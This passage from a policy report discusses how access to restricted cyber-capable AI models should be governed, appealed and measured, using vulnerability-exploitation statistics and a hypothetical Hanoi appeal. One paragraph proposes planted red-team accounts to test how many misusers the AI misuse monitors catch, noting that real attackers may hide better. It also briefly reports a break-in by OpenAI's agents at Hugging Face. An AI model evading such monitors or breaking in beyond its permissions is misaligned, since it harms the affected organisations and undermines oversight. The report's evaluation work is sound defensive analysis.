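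An independent body would therefore need a legal basis, its own income and salaries high enough that companies can't easily hire away its staff. It could answer to both companies and governments through a board on which neither has a majority. Maintainers and hospitals would hold the remaining seats. The body would need access to lists of users, records of refusals and samples of logs. It doesn't need details of unfixed flaws, and should refuse to hold them so that it doesn't become another target like Gold Eagle.

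### Precedents for dividing control

American rules on dangerous pathogens split control among several organisations. The health and agriculture departments list the regulated germs and toxins and register the laboratories that keep them. The FBI checks each scientist's background, and the laboratory decides which scientists need access. The health department's inspector general can impose fines, and a scientist who fails the check can appeal to the department in writing.

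The split didn't prevent serious mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon disclosed that an army laboratory in Utah had for years shipped live anthrax, believing it was dead. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the programme because the departments that run it also have laboratories it inspects. An AI regulator that runs powerful models would have the same conflict of interest.

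The comparison with the pathogen programme fails on scale and speed. Fewer than 300 laboratories take part in that programme, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need models like Mythos. Anthrax will be about as dangerous in five years as it is today, but a free AI model may match a restricted one within months. Officials review the pathogen rules every two years, and the rules have no suitable way to handle such rapid change.

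The CVE programme handles scale much better. MITRE runs it and the US government pays for it, but hundreds of software makers and other organisations assign the numbers that identify vulnerabilities. If a company refuses to assign a number to a researcher's finding, the researcher can appeal cheaply to a higher level of the programme, without going to court.

In April 2025, the US government's contract with MITRE to run the CVE programme nearly expired before CISA extended it. Security teams around the world were relying on funding from one government. An independent AI body should therefore have several funders. Its mistakes could do more harm than the CVE programme's, because a mistaken CVE number is mostly a nuisance, while a mistaken approval could help somebody attack a power grid. Another difference is that the CVE programme rarely has to force a company to do anything.

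The nuclear industry has a closer match for a body between industry and state. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. A separate government regulator has the legal power to close a plant. Because the grades are confidential, the institute's inspectors can be frank, and plant owners take the grades seriously because their insurer does too. But plant owners mostly don't compete for the same customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do, so each would have a commercial interest in how the body treats the other. A defender who was refused access would also learn nothing from confidential grades.

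A reasonable division would let companies choose and monitor users, since they can do both quickly. An independent body would hear appeals, audit the companies and decide when a restriction ends, because a company's own interests do the most damage in these decisions. Governments would set the danger threshold and enforce the body's rulings. The officials who set the threshold should come from a testing institute, not a spy agency, which might want to keep a model to itself. A government could still stop a model in an emergency, but only for a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless a court or the independent body agreed to extend it.

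### An appeal from Hanoi

Suppose a three-person company in Hanoi maintains a program that hospitals in many countries use to send X-ray images between machines. It has 40 suspected flaws and wants to use a restricted model to help work out which are dangerous. Anthropic refuses because the Vietnamese authorities could force the company to hand over its access. That risk exists even if the maintainers are honest. But without the model, the hospitals may keep running software with flaws that attackers will soon be able to find.

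The company can repair two flaws a week, and hospitals take eight weeks to install a patch. Attackers will have an equally good model in 20 weeks. If the company got access today, it would close 2 × (20 − 8) = 24 flaws in time. Each week of delay reduces that number by two, so if the company won access after a 12-week appeal, it would be too late to close any flaws in time. The figures in the table are invented, and they count only flaws that the maintainers can't deal with using free models.

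| Who hears the appeal | Time taken | Flaws closed if the company wins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 weeks | 20 | The same organisation judges the same facts |
| The US government | 10 weeks | 4 | Foreigners are a low priority |
| An independent panel | 3 weeks | 18 | It needs the power to enforce its decision |
| The panel, with another team scanning the code from week 1 | 3 weeks | 22 | The other team learns of the flaws |

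Anthropic would be the fastest, and it already lets applicants try again after seven days. But the applicant's location hasn't changed, so the result probably won't either. Anthropic also has more to lose from wrongly admitting the company than from wrongly refusing it. Newspapers will name Anthropic if it admits the company and somebody misuses the model, but hardly anyone will connect a refusal to a later criminal attack on a hospital through the X-ray program.

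American officials have a similar reason to refuse. They would also have to help a foreign company whose users are mostly foreign, at the risk of helping the Vietnamese government. They might know something Anthropic doesn't, such as that one of the maintainers works for an intelligence service. Rasser wants a path for allies to accept each other's security reviews. A similar arrangement for vetting people could help a maintainer in Japan, but not one in Hanoi.

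An independent panel could look for conditions that reduce the risk instead of just approving or refusing access. It might let the maintainers use the model for only three months, only on their own program and in a monitored workspace outside Vietnam. If that still seemed too dangerous, the panel could ask an approved security team in another country to scan the program and send the results privately. The company would never have access to the model, but hospitals would get most of the benefit. The scan should start during the appeal, because the flaws exist whatever the outcome.

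Secret evidence is the hardest part. If the panel relies on intelligence that the maintainers can't see, they can't point out mistakes, such as that it concerns somebody else with the same name. In such cases, British immigration courts appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues against it on the person's behalf. This is imperfect, because the advocate usually can't discuss the evidence with the person after seeing it, but it is better than having nobody challenge the evidence.

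Some refusals would need to be reviewed in less than three weeks. After the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face had to examine a log of more than 17,000 events. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, recounts that AI did this in hours rather than the usual days, once the company had switched to an open-weight model. Ondrejka's employer sells AI software to the military and would gain from looser rules, as he acknowledges, but the example supports his argument. The panel would need someone on call to order temporary access for the victim of an attack, perhaps for 48 hours and under close monitoring.

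The panel's ruling would also depend on the American government's cooperation. If the panel ordered Anthropic to admit the Hanoi company and the Commerce Department then required an export licence, as it did for every foreigner in June, Anthropic would have to obey the department. So the government would have to agree in advance to follow the panel's decisions, or at least to explain to the panel within a few days why it overruled one.

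## How could such a framework be judged over time?

Restricted access succeeds by preventing attacks, but nobody can count the attacks it prevents. Comparing one year with the next doesn't solve this, because attackers and defenders both get better tools in the meantime. If break-ins rise by 20%, the framework may have failed, or it may have prevented a rise of 60%.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, warns that AI's cyber abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them, with no widely accepted way to track them. It compares the present with the early internet, when companies could easily show what a new product did but not how secure it was, so security got less attention. Similarly, AISI can measure how far a model gets through a simulated network, but no comparable test shows whether a hospital has become harder to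 attack.

It is also unclear what would count as an advantage for defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists several possibilities, including fewer attacks, less damage, lower spending on defence and less inconvenience. These can move in opposite directions. A hospital that disconnects its scanners from the internet suffers fewer attacks but more inconvenience. Lohn thinks that a single measure of the balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask whether AI is shifting the balance toward attackers or defenders.

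Asking experts doesn't settle the matter either. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% of experts said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, yet more than 80% said it would very likely improve every kind of defence they were asked about. A framework therefore needs several indicators, each defined precisely enough that two people measuring it would get the same number.

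### How fast do attackers move?

The most quoted indicator is the time between a flaw's publication and the first attack that exploits it. Figures for 2025 range from 120 days after publication to seven days before it.

VulnCheck's median of 120 days fell to 80 in the first half of 2026. It covers every flaw that attackers were first seen using in the period, as Garrity explains in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). A flaw from 2019 that they first used last March therefore counts as about seven years. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of five days, down from 8.5, because it measures how long flaws take to reach CISA's list of exploited flaws. Google's figure is a mean, which can go below zero when attacks start before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to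 minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025.

The negative mean alone can't show that attackers routinely strike before a patch exists, though Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets it that way. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after the patch. The share of exploited flaws that were attacked on or before the day they were published is more informative. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, reports that by VulnCheck's count this share fell from 29% in 2025 to 23% in the first half of 2026.

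The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 days to 80 also needs careful interpretation. Attackers exploited about 200 of the newly published flaws within 31 days, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025, so most of the change must come from flaws more than a month old. A large increase in new flaws can also lower the median without attackers working any faster, because they have more recent flaws to choose from.

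People disagree about whether a shorter time is bad. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, sees the decline since 2018 as a sign of progress, because attackers prefer to reuse old flaws but now have to find new ones. That is plausible if defenders are patching old flaws more thoroughly. If they aren't, attackers have just become faster, so this indicator means little unless we also measure how quickly users install patches.

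### Two different figures of 1.4%

The share of flaws that attackers exploit is just as easy to misread. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of all flaws. Mosk's study of Project Glasswing also gives 1.4% for the selected firms before they had the model, but the two figures measure different things.

VulnCheck counted 495 flaws of any age that were newly exploited in the first half of 2026 and divided them by the roughly 35,000 flaws published in those six months. The 2019 flaw is included in the first number but not the second. Mosk instead followed a fixed group, the flaws that the 13 firms published in the six months before the launch, and counted those that attackers exploited within a month.

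Applying something close to Mosk's method to all software shows that about 200 of the 35,000 flaws, or about 0.6%, were exploited within 31 days. A new flaw in a large American firm's product was therefore more than twice as likely as an average one to be exploited that quickly. Comparing the two 1.4% figures directly would hide this difference, because they measure different things. By a third measure, from VulnCheck (2026), attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's flaws by the end of that year. That measure allows almost a year for a flaw published in January to be exploited, but only a few days for one published in late December.

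Garrity compares unlike figures himself. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, which he considers in line with the 1.4% for flaws in general. But the 1.3% is for a fixed group, so the 0.6% is a closer comparison, though still rough because many of the AI-found flaws had been public for more than a month. Attackers may have used AI-found flaws more often than others, but it's unclear from the data because there are only 14 cases and researchers pointed AI at popular products.

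### What a steady share can hide

The share of disclosed flaws that VulnCheck lists as exploited held steady at 1.4% as disclosures doubled, but the number of exploited flaws rose. Clubic reports that the company had added 1,363 flaws to its list by mid-November, compared with 884 in all of 2025. It added about 80 a month in the first half of the year and about 190 a month after that. A security team that tracked only the share would have missed this increase.

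Some of that rise may come from better detection. VulnCheck now adds some flaws to its list automatically when its decoy systems record an attack. CISA's list grew more slowly, from 245 flaws in 2025 to 283 by November 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on which list is used.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now add entries to the CVE list, so the published number can grow even if software and attackers stay the same.

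Rising disclosures are also ambiguous because they could mean that defenders are searching better or that programmers are writing worse code. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports that Kaspersky counted 2.9 times as many new flaws in July to September 2026 as a year earlier. Worse code is a real possibility, since Aspen Digital cites tests in which AI models produced a vulnerability in 45% of coding tasks, and in about 30% for the reasoning models of late 2025.

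One way to tell is to check when the faulty code was added, which open-source projects record. If most newly found flaws are ten years old, defenders are clearing a backlog, whereas if most are from last year, programmers are adding new ones. Makers of closed products don't publish this history, so *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* uses the number of affected releases as a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a public data tool, at least shows which organisations account for a rise.

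The lists of exploited flaws also have gaps. According to Zero Day Clock, internet decoys have detected only about a quarter of the flaws known to be exploited, including 45% of those in network devices, 2% in operating systems and none in Apple's products. CISA's list, which focuses on US government networks, included 72% of the exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' products but only 6% of those in Chinese products.

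Small clinics can fall into the same gap. OpenEMR is a free health records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers began exploiting five OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of their entry in the CVE list. VulnCheck's decoys eventually recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, but CISA had listed none of them by 4 December. Judging a framework by CISA's list alone would therefore miss attacks on defenders like small clinics, which access programmes also tend to overlook.

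### A scorecard

Repair is somewhat easier to measure than attack, but only until the patch is released. Before Glasswing, the selected firms took 90 days or less to fix 28% of the flaws that the Zero Day Initiative sent them. Aspen Digital reports that companies that hire the testing firm Cobalt cut their time to fix serious problems from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024, but these are companies that care enough to pay for a test. In a much broader set of applications, half of flaws were still unfixed after 243 days.

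There is no general figure for how often security fixes are installed, but some national figures show how large the problem can be. In September 2026, Windows 10 accounted for about 41% of Windows desktop web traffic in India, and Microsoft now sends security fixes for it only to users who enrol in a separate programme. About one in five Android devices there runs a version for which Google no longer sends critical system fixes, so faster patches don't help their owners.

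Public records can't show how often AI companies wrongly refuse defenders. Counting successful appeals would underestimate this, because many people give up after a refusal. A better method is to have new reviewers judge a random sample of refused requests without knowing the first decision.

Measuring misuse by approved users needs a different method, since a company can count only the cases it catches. It could have testers with approved accounts act like attackers and see how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 6 of 10 testers and have caught 12 real attackers, the true number of attackers is probably around 20. Ten tests are too few for a precise estimate, though, because the result would be consistent with anywhere from 14 to 46 attackers. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 testers, the range narrows to between 17 and 24. Even that estimate is too low if real attackers hide better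 than the testers.

| Indicator | Definition | Data source | Latest value | Known bias | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first exploit | Median days from publication to first known attack, for flaws newly exploited in the period | VulnCheck's list | 80 days (first half of 2026) | A flood of new flaws lowers it | It falls for a year and installation gets no faster |
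| Number exploited | Flaws first seen under attack in the period | VulnCheck's and CISA's lists | 1,363 and 283 (2026, to November) | More decoys find more attacks | It rises for a year on an unchanged set of decoys |
| Share exploited | Share of newly published flaws attacked within a month | The CVE list and VulnCheck's list | About 0.6% (first half of 2026) | Publishing harmless flaws lowers it | It rises, or it falls while the number exploited grows |
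| Time to patch | Share of privately reported flaws fixed within 90 days | Zero Day Initiative | 28% (Glasswing firms, before access) | Leaves out flaws that firms find themselves | It drops by five points after firms get access |
| Time to installation | Days until 90% of the copies in use have the patch | Makers' update records, internet scans | No general figure | Devices that can't get patches may drop out of the count | It is no shorter after a year |
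| Spread of access | Share of approved organisations that are small or foreign, and their median wait | AI companies' records | Incomplete: about 150 joined Glasswing in June, from over 15 countries | Counts accounts that nobody uses | The share hasn't grown by the time a free model catches up |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of refused applicants who met the published criteria | Second review of a random sample | Unknown | Misses defenders who never applied | More than 5% of the sample |
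| Misuse by approved users | Confirmed cases per 1,000 users, adjusted for missed cases | AI companies' logs and planted tests | Unknown | Misses exploits that users copy and run elsewhere | Monitors miss more than half of the tests |
| Lead over open-weight models | Months until a free model matches a restricted one, for each skill | AISI, CAISI and other testers | About 4 to 8 months | Rests on a few models and tests | The restriction continues after the lead is gone |

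The thresholds in the last column are only suggestions, and they apply to different parts of the framework. If the lead over open-weight models disappears, the restriction has stopped working, but defenders may still be using their access well. If the time to install patches does not fall, wider access may be doing little good, even if every applicant gets a fair decision.

None of these indicators measures harm directly. One flaw that attackers use to shut down a hospital matters more than 50 that they use to deface websites, so the scorecard should eventually include figures such as days of lost service. Governments would have to collect these figures, because victims often have reasons not to disclose attacks.

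### Did access cause the change?

A scorecard can show that software became safer after defenders got a model, but not that the model was the reason. Showing that requires a comparison group, as in Mosk's study.

The fairest way to judge such a framework is to use the queue for access. Suppose 300 suppliers of hospital software qualify for a model and the AI company can admit only 100 each quarter. If the company drew lots for the order, the 100 suppliers with access in the first quarter would otherwise differ from the 200 without it only by chance, and no qualified supplier would wait longer than the queue already required. An outside team could scan both groups' products with the same tool before and after that quarter. Counting published flaws instead would favor the suppliers that announced the most.

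The trial should measure flaws fixed, because attacks are too rare to be a useful measure. Even the large firms in Mosk's study each had only about one exploited flaw every two months, and a small supplier might have none for years. A supplier under attack should get help immediately and leave the trial.

The two groups can still affect each other. Attackers might switch from the protected products to suppliers still waiting for access, which would make access look better than it is. Researchers might also move to the waiting suppliers' code, as some did after Glasswing began, which would make access look worse than it is. Drawing lots for whole types of product, such as all X-ray software, would reduce both problems but leave fewer groups to compare.

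If a company won't draw lots, evaluators can still copy parts of Mosk's design. He repeated the analysis with a false launch date, and he followed each flaw for the same number of days so that recent flaws wouldn't look safer just because attackers had had less time to exploit them. He also ran a test that treated each of the 13 firms as one observation. One firm's decisions affect all its flaws, so an evaluator learns less from thousands of flaws at 13 firms than from the same number spread across thousands of firms.

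AI companies could make such comparisons easier by confidentially telling evaluators who has access. Anthropic would lose very little by sharing the names of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June.

These designs measure how access affects defenders, but not how restriction affects attackers. Evaluators could learn more about attackers from the natural experiment that GLM-5.3 created if they had a comparison group. If free models help attackers, attacks using new browser exploits, which the model is good at building, should have grown faster after August 2026 than long attacks on networks, where it is weaker.

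Evaluators should also say in advance what they will count as success. If each of the nine indicators has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that isn't real, and the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. A company that could choose its indicator afterwards would therefore often be able to report a false improvement. Aspen Digital proposes goals of this kind for the whole industry, such as cutting the share of software with critical flaws from about 50% to 25% in five years and 5% in ten. A framework whose head start lasts only months needs quarterly targets.

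### When restrictions should end or change

Each restriction should expire on a fixed date unless whoever imposed it publishes current evidence for keeping it. Otherwise it can easily outlast its reasons, because it mostly harms defenders who were never given access. The National Academies doubt that controls on access can last, and a review every 90 days is better than a yearly one, which would be too slow. If a free model caught up with a restricted one after four months, defenders could wait another eight for a yearly review.

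Individual permissions should expire too, perhaps after a year, so that each firm has to show again that it does defensive work. Renewal should be quick for a firm whose circumstances haven't changed, or small teams will let their access lapse.

Some events should prompt changes before the next review. One is the trigger already described, a test showing that a downloadable model has caught up. If a series of accounts is stolen, the company should tighten its login rules. If somebody steals the model's parameters, tighter rules would mostly hold back defenders, so the company should give more of them access.

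The thresholds for tightening and loosening access should differ. Suppose a company stops admitting new red-team users when its monitors miss more than half of the planted tests. If it resumed admissions as soon as they caught 51%, access could open and close every few weeks. Requiring 70% for two quarters in a row would make access steadier, but it would keep some good applicants waiting.

Companies should also report incidents on a schedule. Within three days, a company could give a first notice of which model was involved, who was affected and how it found out. A full account of the causes could follow within 30 days. The rules should cover near misses, such as a stolen account that the thief never used. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies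 would be more open under a similar arrangement, but it shouldn't protect a company that hides serious harm. Reported incidents would probably rise in the first year even if nothing got worse, so a rise that year should not count as a failure.

### Did Anthropic report on time?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July. It met that deadline by publishing its first update on 22 May, 45 days after the launch.

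Anthropic did less well at updating its public ledger of flaws, a duty that had no single deadline. In his review of the first half of the year, Garrity found that the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries. More than 150 findings had passed the disclosure date set by Anthropic's own policy. By November, the ledger had grown to more than 5,000 reported flaws. A framework should therefore set dates for routine updates as well as for the first report. A company that misses a date should pay a fine rather than have new admissions suspended, because a suspension would punish the applicants.

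### Checking the figures and protecting the data

Outside auditors, whoever appoints them, should recalculate the scorecard from the original records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies a similar idea to Executive Order 14409. The memo objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

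These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the government, and several work closely with the Pentagon. They could probably catch a technical error by the NSA, but they would be less likely to stand up to the Pentagon in a dispute like the one with Anthropic.

The memo also recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would help applicants. It would also give evaluators the definition of "qualified" they need to count how many qualified organisations the government wrongly turned away.

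Different groups need different parts of the data. The public should see the criteria, the quarterly totals and the reasons for each renewal. Approved researchers could study dates of access and records of refusals on a secure system that prevents them from exporting names, much as some statistical agencies let economists study tax records. Auditors would also need samples of the logs, including cases of suspected misuse. None of these groups needs the details of unfixed flaws.

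Even totals can reveal who has access. If only one bank in Malta has it, a table by country and industry would identify that bank to anyone looking for an account to steal. The publisher should combine small groups until no organisation can be identified, and could release the full list of users a year later, when most of their permissions will have expired or changed.
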